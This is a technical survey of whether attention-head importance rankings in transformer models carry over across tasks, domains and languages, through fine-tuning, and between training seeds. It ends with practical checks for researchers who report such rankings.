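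Two tasks' top heads can overlap more by chance if they are concentrated at similar depths. Suppose the top 30 per cent of heads for each task all lie in the same half of the layers. Each task's top heads then make up 60 per cent of the heads in that half, so two random selections of that size from it would share 60 per cent of their heads on average, compared with 30 per cent if drawn from all layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore also tests overlap against random sets with the same distribution across layers. It compares the top $\sqrt{N}$ heads, where $N$ is the total number of heads, so two sets drawn at random from all layers would share about one head.

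Overlap ignores the order within the top set, and it doesn't show whether the shared heads affect performance. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) found that two test settings for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, shared 85 of their top 100 heads. In several such comparisons, removing the heads that only one setting had selected had no detectable effect. The groups were probably too small for this test to show which heads matter, because where the researchers also removed equally small random groups of shared heads, they found no effect either.

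The most practical test is to prune a model using one task's ranking and measure its performance on another task. The test needs a random pruning order as a baseline, because almost any ranking will pass if most heads are dispensable. A ranking can also pass when it disagrees with the second task's own ranking. In the toy model, one ranking might keep heads $a$ and $c$ while the other keeps $b$ and $c$. The two pruned models would work equally well, although they share only head $c$.

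### Early comparisons on translation models and BERT

Michel and colleagues compared each model's masking scores on two datasets. For translation, they used the news test set and MTNT, which comes from a different domain. For BERT, they used MNLI's two validation sets, one of which covers different kinds of text from the training data. The correlation between scores on the two datasets was above 0.5 in both cases, and the heads with the largest effects on one dataset tended to have similar effects on the other.

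"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" suggests that these heads are "universally" important, but the experiment supports a narrower claim because it changed only the kind of text and kept the task the same. However, most masking scores in the translation model were too small to distinguish from noise. Noise lowers a correlation, so the real agreement may be higher than 0.5 suggests.

*Self-Attention Attribution* compared head scores across BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different task. It used the Pearson coefficient, which depends on the scores themselves rather than their order, so a few heads with very high scores can dominate the result. Scores agreed strongly among MNLI, RTE (which also tests whether one sentence follows from another) and MRPC (which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing). The important heads for SST-2, the film-review task, differed from those for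 RTE and MRPC.

The paper concludes that similar tasks use the same heads. The input format could also explain the result, since MNLI, RTE and MRPC all use sentence pairs, while SST-2 uses single sentences. Testing a sentiment task with two sentences, or a grammar task with one, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Fourteen tasks on OPT-66B

In 2022, Bansal and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using the 4,608 heads of OPT-66B and 14 tasks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. They gave the model each question either alone (zero-shot) or after one or five solved examples. Because they didn't fine-tune the model, its weights were the same for every task, whereas the BERT study compared a different fine-tuned model for each task.

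The heads that were important by the gradient score were clustered in the intermediate layers, both on average and for individual tasks. The score used the loss averaged over the tokens of the correct answer.

They then pruned 10 per cent of the heads at a time, using a separate ranking for each task and number of examples. Average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70 per cent of the heads (about 3,200 heads and 15 billion parameters). Zero-shot accuracy rose on two tasks, WSC and CB. The model was more sensitive to losing feed-forward blocks, and they could remove at most 20 per cent of these without much loss of accuracy. Removing 70 per cent of the heads and 20 per cent of the feed-forward blocks together lowered average zero-shot accuracy by 5 points.

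This is a higher share of heads than Michel and colleagues could remove from BERT or their translation model. But most of the 14 tasks ask the model to choose between given answers. The sink-head experiments of Sok and colleagues showed that accuracy on such questions can hold up while performance on written solutions collapses, so OPT-66B may not be able to lose 70 per cent of its heads in general use.

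The rankings of every pair of tasks were positively correlated at the 0.01 significance level, but with so many heads, even a weak correlation can be significant. Agreement was weakest for ReCoRD, a reading task with long passages. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.13 with those of COPA (choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event) and Winogrande (identifying what a word such as "it" refers to).

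Changing the number of examples in the prompt also changed the ranking for the same task. Averaged over the 14 tasks, the correlation was 0.39 between zero-shot and one-shot rankings, 0.37 between zero-shot and five-shot, and 0.41 between one-shot and five-shot. A correlation of 0.13 between two tasks looks less extreme given that rankings for the same task correlated at only about 0.4.

Noise may account for part of the disagreement. If two rankings of the heads for the same task, computed from separate examples, correlated at 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between tasks would appear as about 0.4. Splitting each dataset in half and ranking the heads on each half would show how high a correlation between tasks the noise allows, but the study doesn't report such a test.

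### Pruning with another task's ranking

Bansal and colleagues pruned the model for COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD using four rankings: the task's own, an aggregate that averages the scores of all 14 tasks, and those of the tasks with the highest and lowest correlations. With all four, zero-shot accuracy barely changed until half the heads were gone. The comparison didn't include a random order, so it isn't clear how much the rankings helped preserve accuracy.

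Differences appeared when 70 per cent of heads were removed, with accuracy on COPA and Winogrande falling sharply under ReCoRD's ranking. The fall was smaller with one example in the prompt and disappeared with five. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that the important heads for different tasks converge as the prompt contains more examples.

A task's own ranking isn't always the best one for it. At 70 per cent, ReCoRD did better with the aggregate ranking than with its own. Averaging over 14 tasks may cancel enough of the noise in each task's scores to outweigh the loss of information specific to ReCoRD. An engineer who wants to preserve performance on one task could therefore benefit from scoring heads on several.

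They also tested the aggregate ranking on two tasks that were not used to compute it. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, accuracy stayed within 1 to 2 points of the accuracy with MathQA's own ranking. This is good evidence of transfer only if the intact model scored well above chance, because otherwise no ranking could lower its accuracy much. The aggregate ranking worked less well on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. LAMBADA has no answer choices, so its format may matter as much as its subject.

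### Two figures that are hard to reconcile

Bansal and colleagues compared the top 30 per cent of heads for each task to check whether the tasks share important heads despite their low rank correlation. The overlap was 71 per cent between ReCoRD and COPA and 76 per cent between ReCoRD and Winogrande. These overlaps are surprisingly high for a correlation of 0.13.

To see why, write each head's position as a number from 0 (least important) to 1 (most important). The top 30 per cent then have an average position of 0.85, and the rest 0.35. If the overlap is $s$, a share of $0.3s$ of all heads belongs to both top sets, compared with $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ by chance. If the order within the top and bottom groups is random, the covariance of the positions is

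$$(0.85-0.35)^2\,(0.3s-0.09).$$

Dividing by the variance of the positions, which is 1/12, gives the rank correlation:

$$\rho = 12 \times 0.25 \times (0.3s - 0.09) = 3(0.3s - 0.09).$$

An overlap of 71 per cent should therefore give a correlation of 0.37, and 76 per cent should give 0.41. A correlation of 0.13 corresponds to an overlap of only 44 per cent.

The reported figures could both be right if the rankings disagree strongly within the groups. If all the disagreement is among the heads outside both top sets, their order for ReCoRD would have to be almost the reverse of their order for COPA, with a correlation of about −0.8. Alternatively, heads in only one top set could rank near the top for that task and near the bottom for the other. In the most extreme case, this would bring the overall correlation to zero or below, so a milder version could produce 0.13.

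Either pattern would be odd for two tasks that supposedly share most of their important heads. The overlaps and correlations may also come from different scores or settings, or one of the figures may be wrong. Recomputing both measures from the same scores with the study's public code would settle the question.

The pruning results can't settle the question, because either overlap could explain the sharp fall in accuracy. Keeping ReCoRD's top 30 per cent removes about 400 of COPA's 1,382 top heads if the overlap is 71 per cent, and about 770 if it is 44 per cent. Important heads also cluster in the intermediate layers, so even the higher overlaps should be compared with random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer.

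### Partial overlap with induction heads

Bansal and colleagues also asked whether heads that matter for many tasks perform induction, the copying role described earlier. They gave every head two scores on random tokens, so that the meaning of the text couldn't affect the result. The prefix-matching score, much like the earlier induction score, uses a head's attention to measure induction. The copying score measures how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to most.

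Only a few heads had high prefix-matching scores, all in layer 31 or later. More heads scored well on copying, mostly in layer 41 or later. To compare these scores with importance, the researchers summed each score over the whole model and measured how much of the total remained as they removed the least important heads.

Removing the least important 20 per cent of heads left much of the prefix-matching total intact, and the total fell steeply only after 40 per cent had been removed. The heads with low importance therefore did little prefix matching. The copying total fell quickly from the start, which means that many unimportant heads can copy too. Heads that were important when the prompt contained solved examples had higher prefix-matching scores than heads that were important when it did not, as one would expect if induction helps a model use examples.

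The relationship also varied by task. Removing unimportant heads initially reduced the induction total less for HellaSwag and ReCoRD than for OpenBookQA. These results show that importance and induction overlap, but not that induction makes a head important, because a head can perform induction on random tokens and do something else in a real question.

### Rankings across languages

*Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (Kim, Besacier and colleagues, 2021) studies a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. The model was tested on the same sentences in all five languages, so differences in content couldn't affect the comparison.

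They first ranked heads by properties of their attention weights, such as confidence, and found that the important heads were the same for every language. They also used a slower method based on BLEU, in which they rescored the remaining heads after every removal until none were left. For the 96 encoder heads, this takes 4,656 rounds of translation per language.

With either approach, they could remove about 30 per cent of the heads with little loss of BLEU and no retraining. They found no significant difference between pruning with language-specific rankings and with a shared one, although the BLEU-based method revealed some exceptions. One encoder-decoder head ranked as the least important for Korean but quite important for the other four languages. Masking it raised BLEU by 0.03 for Korean and lowered it by up to 0.5 for the others. One encoder head was very important for Korean but not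 for Spanish.

The high agreement is less surprising because the model always translates into English, so much of what the decoder does is the same for every source language. A model that translates from English into several languages would be a harder test.

Rankings based on attention can also exaggerate how much the important heads overlap between languages. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examined heads in EuroLLM 1.7B that link words needed to resolve an ambiguity. For gender, the overlap between languages was high when the researchers selected heads by attention weight, but substantially lower when they selected heads by how much modifying them improved accuracy.

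Comparisons across languages need a separate random control for each language. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* reports the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, in per cent:

| Language | All heads on | 50 random heads off | 50 retrieval heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.2 | 67.2 | 20.8 |
| Chinese | 62.4 | 45.2 | 25.6 |
| German | 59.2 | 41.6 | 2.0 |
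| Swahili | 48.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |

Masking retrieval heads lowered scores by 44 points in Swahili and 52 in English, while masking random heads lowered them by 34 points in Swahili and only 6 in English. Most of the Swahili loss may therefore reflect how fragile the model's Swahili is, rather than a need for retrieval heads in particular.

### Before and after fine-tuning

An engineer who prunes a model before fine-tuning assumes that the heads that matter for its original training task will also matter for the new one. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Why Can You Lay Off Heads?*, tested this on RoBERTa-Large, which was trained to fill in hidden words, as BERT was. They fine-tuned it on four tasks, with five seeds for each, and used gradient scores normalised within each layer.

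For each task, they found the set $D$ of heads that the fine-tuned model needed to keep 90 per cent of its performance. They then pruned the pre-trained model to a given level of performance at filling in words, which left a set $P$, and calculated

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap D|}{|D|}.$$

When the pre-trained model kept about 75 per cent of its original performance, recall was above 90 per cent for all four tasks. Fewer than half of the heads were left then, so a random selection of the same size would have had a recall below 50 per cent. This is strong evidence of overlap, though normalising both rankings within layers may have increased the overlap by spreading the two sets more evenly across layers.

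How much a head changes during fine-tuning is a poor predictor of its importance. Chiang and Chen found a correlation of at most 0.10 between how far a head's attention weights moved and how important the head was. More recently, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined whole layers across four models and six datasets, and found that the layers that changed most weren't necessarily the ones that mattered most to the task.

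That study also found that high overlap between two tasks' important components was associated with worse performance on the second task after fine-tuning on the first. Fine-tuning for one task can make a component less useful for the other, and this can do more damage when the tasks share more components. High overlap therefore makes it safer to reuse a ranking for pruning, but not necessarily to reuse a fine-tuned model.

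### Domains and tasks in recent language models

In the broadest recent comparison, *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) scored heads in 18 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used passages that a model could recite from its training data, such as code, legal documents and ordinary prose. To score each head, they replaced its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how much the recited text changed. The printed formula counts the tokens that stay the same, which would give the least important heads the highest scores, so it should presumably count the tokens that change.

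Converting their Jaccard figures to overlaps gives roughly these results for the top 20 per cent of heads, where chance is 20 per cent:

| Model | Overlap between domains | Overlap within a domain | Heads in the top set for every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 68% | 73% | 4.7% |
| OLMo2 32B | 34% | 95% | 3.1% |
| OLMo3 32B | 37% | 98% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 1B | 63% | 73% | 1.6% |
| Pythia 12B | 26% | 81% | 0% |
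| StarCoder 7B | 24% | 98% | 0% |

The comparison within domains shows how much agreement to expect when the kind of text stays the same. The OPT-66B study had no such baseline. In the two small models, overlap between domains was almost as high as within them. In the larger models it was much lower, in some cases barely above chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models use separate heads for different domains, while a small group of heads matters in almost every domain. In three of the 18 models, however, no head was in the top set for every domain.

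Ties may have inflated the agreement within domains. Each recited passage has 32 tokens, so a head's score on one passage can take only 33 values, and many heads must tie. If the software broke ties by the heads' positions in the model, the same heads would repeatedly fill the top set. Recitation may also depend on more specialised heads than ordinary tasks do.

Studies find that different types of task share some of their important heads, but they disagree about which tasks overlap most. *ALPS* (2025) compared the top 10 per cent of heads for general, coding and mathematics data. The heads for general and coding tasks overlapped notably, perhaps because the coding data contained many instructions in ordinary language. The heads for mathematics were more distinct. *CASS* (2026) instead found a moderate overlap between coding and mathematics, and little between many other pairs of tasks.

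The way CASS scores heads partly explains the low overlaps. A head's score for a task is how far its contribution to that task exceeds its average contribution across tasks. A head that contributes heavily and equally to every task scores zero, so the method leaves out the heads that all tasks share. It can identify specialised heads but can't show how much of a model is specialised.

Other work finds that, for narrower functions, some of the same heads rank highly across datasets. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (2026) reports high rank correlations between four datasets that combine images and text, with about 30 heads highly active on all of them. The paper ranks heads by activity rather than by the damage from masking them, but masking the top heads did hurt performance on complex reasoning tasks.

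*Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) found even closer agreement, on a much smaller set of candidates. The researchers looked for retrieval heads in Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a model that turns text into vectors for searching. They used questions that require several documents and scored each head by its attention from the question to the clue that leads to the next document. They chose the top eight heads in layer 23 using the 2WikiMultihopQA question set. On MuSiQue, a different question set, the same eight heads scored highest once the sample reached 250 questions.

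Two random sets of eight from the layer's 32 heads would share two heads on average and match perfectly about once in 10.5 million tries. Chance doesn't explain the agreement, but both question sets have the same structure, and the comparison covers only one layer, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Song and colleagues also note that their results don't give a causal explanation of how the model reasons.

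*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests why some heads are shared across tasks while others are task-specific. It separates heads that help a model recognise what kind of answer a prompt calls for from heads that help it learn which answer goes with which input. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, as were induction heads, but the learning heads varied a lot.

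To test this, the researchers removed the top 3 per cent of recognition heads found on SST-2 and measured performance on six other datasets. In three Llama models, accuracy on RTE and two other datasets dropped to nearly zero. Guessing between RTE's two answers would score about 50 per cent, so the models must have mostly stopped giving valid answers, which is what losing recognition heads should cause. The effect was smaller on two further datasets and in two Qwen models. In Yi-34B, performance dropped on different datasets, so even heads with a general function don't transfer the same way in every model.

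## Testing whether a ranking holds when training is repeated

A ranking can change even when the task and the data stay the same, because training and scoring both involve random choices. What a disagreement between two runs means depends on which step the researcher repeated:

| Repeated step | What differs between runs | Does a head's number identify it across runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the scores on one fixed model | The sample of examples, or the random choices made in fitting gates | Yes, it is the same head |
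| Fine-tuning from the same pre-trained weights | The new output layer and usually the order of the data | Yes, every run starts with the same heads |
| Pre-training from scratch | All the starting weights | No |

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it can't be used to match heads across pre-training runs. Each layer adds its heads' outputs together, and swapping two heads along with all their matrices leaves the sum unchanged. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they share a design and training data. Researchers have to match the heads by behaviour before they can compare anything else.

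### Refitting the scores on one model

Repeating masking or gradient scoring on a fixed model with the same examples gives essentially the same scores, but learned selections can still vary. Causal Head Gating selected very different heads across ten seeds on syntax, much as chance determines whether head $a$ or head $b$ is selected in the toy model.

Other learned selections change less when training is repeated. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains a model to reject jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) by learning which heads to rescale and by how much. Across three seeds and five models, two runs shared 73.6 per cent of their selected heads on average, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The average rejection rate was 96.7 per cent, close to the original 96.6. About a quarter of the selected heads therefore seem to be interchangeable with others.

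*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses dictionaries of learned features to score heads in image models. Retraining the dictionaries for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave almost the same ranking each time, with rank correlations of at least 0.989. In the image component of InternVL, however, the Jaccard index between two runs fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest, where the selections overlapped by 40 per cent. Intervening on the selected heads also had no effect in that model. The paper suggests that where the selection is unstable, there is no localised circuit to find. Redundant heads could also explain both results, since each run could select different ones and the others would compensate for the intervention.

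Perfect agreement across seeds is informative only if the seed changes some part of the experiment. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected the same heads with all five seeds when the evidence in a prompt had a fixed arrangement. With a random arrangement, the three seeds it lists gave sets of eight, seven and six heads. Five heads were in all three sets, and nine in at least one. The random arrangement is the better test of stability because a fixed one may give the same input for every seed.

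### Fine-tuning BERT with five seeds

In the BERT study by Prasanna and colleagues, the five seeds for each of the nine tasks set the starting values of the new output layer, while the pre-trained weights were always the same. To compare which heads survived pruning in each run, they used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $\bar P$ is the observed agreement, the share of cases, over all heads and all pairs of runs, in which both runs keep the head or both remove it. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a share $p$ of heads survives on average, $P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

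For all nine tasks, kappa was between 0.15 and 0.32. Roughly half the heads survived each run, so two runs would agree on 50 per cent of heads by chance. A kappa of 0.15 corresponds to agreement on about 58 per cent of heads, and 0.32 to 66 per cent. By the same formula, the selections in *AttentionSwitch* have a kappa of about 0.67.

Prasanna and colleagues also report a Cochran Q test, which did not show that the five sets of surviving heads were significantly similar. That test compares only how many heads survive in each run, so kappa, which measures whether the same heads survive, is better evidence.

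Their explanation is that most heads have low, nearly equal importance scores, so at any step many of them could be removed with similar results. Suppose the true scores of 100 heads lie within 0.01 of one another, and a new seed shifts each score by about 0.02. Chance then mostly determines which of these heads score lowest. Early differences can also grow, because removing a head changes the scores of the remaining heads.

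Like rank correlation, kappa gives each dispensable head as much weight as an essential one, so it can be low even when the same small group of important heads survives in every run.

### Random subnetworks and heads that survive every seed

To see how much the choice mattered, Prasanna and colleagues compared the surviving heads and feed-forward blocks with random sets of the same size. They also built "bad" sets from the pruned components, adding some survivors to match the size. They tested each set as it was, then reset it to the pre-trained weights and fine-tuned it again. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four tasks:

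| Task | Full model | Survivors | Random set | Survivors, retrained | Random set, retrained | "Bad" set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84 | 76 | 64 | 80 | 79 | 80 |
| QNLI | 92 | 83 | 69 | 89 | 84 | 77 |
| QQP | 91 | 83 | 74 | 89 | 88 | 82 |
| SST-2 | 93 | 84 | 69 | 87 | 89 | 86 |

Without retraining, the surviving heads scored 9 to 15 points higher than the random sets. Some of this gap comes from choosing and testing the surviving heads on the same data. After retraining, the gap nearly disappeared on three of the four tasks, and the random set did slightly better on SST-2.

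Roughly three quarters of the feed-forward blocks, or about nine of the 12, survived pruning. A "bad" set of the same size would then contain the three pruned blocks and six survivors, so its good performance is weak evidence that the pruned components are useful by themselves.

The super-survivors, which remained in all five runs, made up 10 to 26 per cent of the model's weights for most tasks. That share alone doesn't show that the model has a stable core, because if survival were random at the rates above, about four heads and three feed-forward blocks would still survive all five runs, and they would hold about 17 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings.

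Without retraining, the super-survivors did not work on their own. They scored 34 per cent on MNLI, no better than guessing. After retraining, they averaged only about 10 points below the full model. Prasanna and colleagues found that random and "bad" sets of the same small size did nearly as well on six of the nine tasks. They conclude that the super-survivors survived for reasons other than holding unique linguistic information that the tasks required.

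Results for individual tasks are more mixed. On MRPC, RTE and WNLI, even the retrained super-survivors scored within a few points of always giving the most common answer, so ties there mean little. The other ties were on MNLI, QQP and SST-2. On CoLA, the grammar task, super-survivors scored 0.49 on a scale where guessing gives 0, while the random set scored 0.15 and the "bad" set 0.13. On STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, the same three sets scored 0.80, 0.12 and 0.13. On QNLI, super-survivors scored 83 per cent and the "bad" set 57. Components that survive every seed therefore seem replaceable on some tasks and valuable on others.

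Averaging scores over several runs is one way to get a steadier ranking. Liu and Chen (2023), in *Picking the Underused Heads*, fine-tuned BART-large, an encoder-decoder model, to summarise dialogues. The gradient scores varied between three runs with different seeds and learning rates, so they averaged the scores and excluded heads whose scores varied a lot. Masking the highest-ranked heads in every layer without retraining lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human summaries, by 3.4 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the lowest-ranked heads. The averaged ranking therefore contains some information about importance. Because the learning rate also changed between runs, the variation in scores can't be attributed to the seed alone.

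### Matching heads between pre-training runs

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) pre-trained 1,210 small decoder-only models in 26 configurations, with 2 to 12 layers and up to 124 million parameters. They trained 50 copies of each configuration with up to eight layers and five copies of each 12-layer configuration.

They matched heads by their attention patterns. For a head $h$ in one copy $m$, the procedure has four steps:

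1. Run 100 prompts through copy $m$ and another copy $n$, and record every head's table of attention weights.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the table of $h$ and that of each head in the same layer of copy $n$, averaged over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest of these averages.
4. Repeat for every other copy and average the results.

With $N$ copies and prompts $p$, the stability of head $h$ is

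$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\; \max_{j}\; \operatorname{mean}_p \cos\big(A_h^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\big).$$

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the output. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually 40 to 80 per cent of the way through the model, and the gap between the most and least stable layers tended to grow with the number of layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches were at a similar depth.

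A high $S_h$ may not mean that a particular head recurs, because several heads in one copy can match the same head in another. Bali and colleagues found that early and late heads resemble the other heads in their own layer, while middle heads are more distinct. If all the heads in a layer have similar patterns, any of them will match well. Comparing $S_h$ with the head's similarity to the other heads in its layer of the same model would help separate recurrence from similarity within a layer.

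The causal mask also inflates the score for short prompts, because the first token can attend only to itself. In a two-token prompt, heads can differ only in how they distribute the second token's attention. If one head puts all of it on the first token and another puts all of it on the second, their cosine similarity is still 0.5. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to greater variation in how tokens interact, but the inflated scores for short prompts could explain part of the drop.

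### Weight decay and the residual stream

The choice of optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, clearly affected stability. AdamW is a version of the optimiser Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. It raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward networks, but made little difference in the 2- and 4-layer models that had these networks. Perplexity was nearly unchanged in most cases.

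Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all ten configurations with 8 or 12 layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.84. The perfect correlations for two-layer models are uninformative because any two points lie on a line. The AdamW experiment supports a link between large weights and instability, but the mechanism is uncertain. Smaller query weights can spread attention more evenly, which makes attention patterns more alike. AdamW might therefore raise the stability score partly by making the patterns less distinctive.

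The residual stream was more stable than the heads in all configurations. This is plausible because two models can divide the same work differently among their heads and the heads' outputs can still add up to similar vectors. But Bali and colleagues measured the stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether the same inputs have similar vectors in both models, and the heads with cosine similarity of attention weights. Although both measures can reach 1, a score of 0.9 doesn't represent the same degree of similarity on each, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

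### Whether unstable heads matter more in later layers

Bali and colleagues also report that unstable heads become more important, relative to others in their layer, as depth increases. If true, this would be a problem for interpretability, because the heads most important to explain would be the least likely to recur in another model.

They tested this by masking each head of one copy with zeros and measuring the rise in perplexity. They then calculated the correlation between that rise and stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, and tended to become more negative with depth.

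The evidence is too weak for a firm conclusion. In a layer with eight heads, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 0.05 level. The perplexity figures came from 100 short prompts, which total at most about 8,000 tokens if they had their intended length. All the masking scores for a configuration came from a single trained copy. Most configurations have 49 others, so repeating the calculation on those would show whether the trend holds.

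Even if the trend is real, sink heads might explain it. These heads attend mostly to the first token, which makes them easy to match between models, and removing them often does little harm. They can be especially common in late layers. If a late layer mixes sink heads with more active ones, its stable heads would look unimportant.

The study measured whether attention patterns recur when training is repeated, but not whether importance rankings do. A more direct test would match heads between training runs, then compare the masking scores of each matched pair.

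### The same kind of head in a different place

Previous-token heads can recur when training is repeated, but in different layers. Trott measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. This attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four models. Between seeds of the same model, its development over training was almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.99, but the layer where it was strongest varied much more.

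Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar split for heads that help with ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb", where "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half of the nine seeds of Pythia 14M and in layer 4 in the rest.

A method that matches heads only within a layer would miss this kind of recurrence. A head's attention to the previous token or a clarifying word is only a clue to what the head does. Trott didn't test whether removing the previous-token heads affected predictions. Rivière and Trott tested removal only in the main versions of two models, not across the nine seeds.

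### When importance settles during training

Michel and colleagues pruned a small translation model at different points in training and concluded that training determines the important heads early, though not immediately. But they measured how much pruning reduced the model's performance at each point, and didn't compare the rankings from different points. The model could have had the same number of dispensable heads after 10 and 40 passes through the training data even if the heads themselves were different.

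In their work on ambiguous words, Rivière and Trott disabled two layer-3 heads in Pythia 14M at different stages of training by setting the heads' query and key matrices to zero, which makes a head spread its attention evenly. Disabling one head did more harm early in training, while disabling the other did more harm later. They call this "passing the baton". A model can therefore learn a function early and still change which head it depends on.

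Behnke and Heafield (2020), in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, tested whether engineers can choose which heads to remove before training is finished. They trained a Turkish-to-English model with 144 heads for 12,000 batches and saved a checkpoint. In each cycle that followed, they trained the model for 8,000 more batches, removed eight heads and reset the rest to the checkpoint. When enough heads were gone, they trained the smaller model to the end.

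Pruning removed the heads with the lowest confidence, which is the average of a head's largest attention weight, rather than those with the lowest gradient scores. Average BLEU on three test sets was 22.6 for the full model, 22.5 with 72 per cent of heads removed, and 22.0 with 78 per cent removed. The 72 per cent model translated about 1.5 times as fast, but the repeated cycles make training longer. For a smaller English-to-German model, pruning 81 per cent of encoder heads raised the total number of training updates from 475,000 to 620,000.

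Behnke and Heafield also trained the pruned English-to-German architectures from new random weights. These models scored 0.2 to 0.4 BLEU lower than the pruned ones. The gap was largest at 75 per cent pruning and shrank back to 0.2 at 88 per cent, although the paper describes it as widening with more pruning. The early training of the surviving heads therefore seems to help a little.

Neither experiment shows that confidence identified the right heads, because the study did not compare them with randomly chosen heads that kept the same checkpoint weights. Budhraja and colleagues removed 75 per cent of heads at random from trained models and lost only 0.87 and 0.46 BLEU after further training. Confidence probably helped, since removing 72 per cent of heads by confidence led to a smaller loss, but the models and languages also differed.

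Whole methods can also be hard to repeat. Behnke and Heafield applied Voita and colleagues' published code for learned gates to English-to-German translation. Their model lost 2.0 BLEU with 53 per cent of heads removed, and changing the training settings didn't help. Voita and colleagues' English-to-Russian model had lost only 0.24 BLEU with 60 per cent removed.

### Practical checks

These results suggest several checks for anyone who reports a ranking of heads:

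1. Use several seeds, and state which step they repeat. Refitting gates on one model reveals nothing about how a new fine-tuning run would turn out. Five runs are a reasonable minimum, but a head that a method selects 80 per cent of the time will appear in all five only 33 per cent of the time.

2. Give confidence intervals for the scores. Resampling the test examples shows how precise a score is for one trained model. It can't show how much the score would vary between models, however many examples there are. That takes separate runs. With five of them, a 95 per cent interval for the average score extends about 1.24 standard deviations to either side. If the intervals of two heads overlap heavily, their order shouldn't decide which one to remove.

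3. Compare the ranking with random pruning, using several random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. With retraining, a few sets may be enough. Budhraja and colleagues averaged three, and the standard deviation was under 0.7 per cent of the BLEU score, or about 0.2 points. Without retraining, random sets can differ far more. When Xu removed eight further random sets from OLMo 1B, accuracy varied by only about 1 point, but in Pythia 1B it varied enormously. Xu considers one set adequate if its effect is small, and recommends at least five if the effect is large or in an unexpected direction. A single set can also have a small effect by luck, so it is safer to use several from the start.

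4. Report the heads found in every run separately from those found in any run, with the numbers expected by chance. If each of five runs picked 20 per cent of heads at random, about 67 per cent of heads would appear at least once and only 0.03 per cent would appear every time. Heads found in every run are the best candidates for irreplaceable ones. Those found in only some runs may be redundant, so it is worth removing them together before calling them unimportant.
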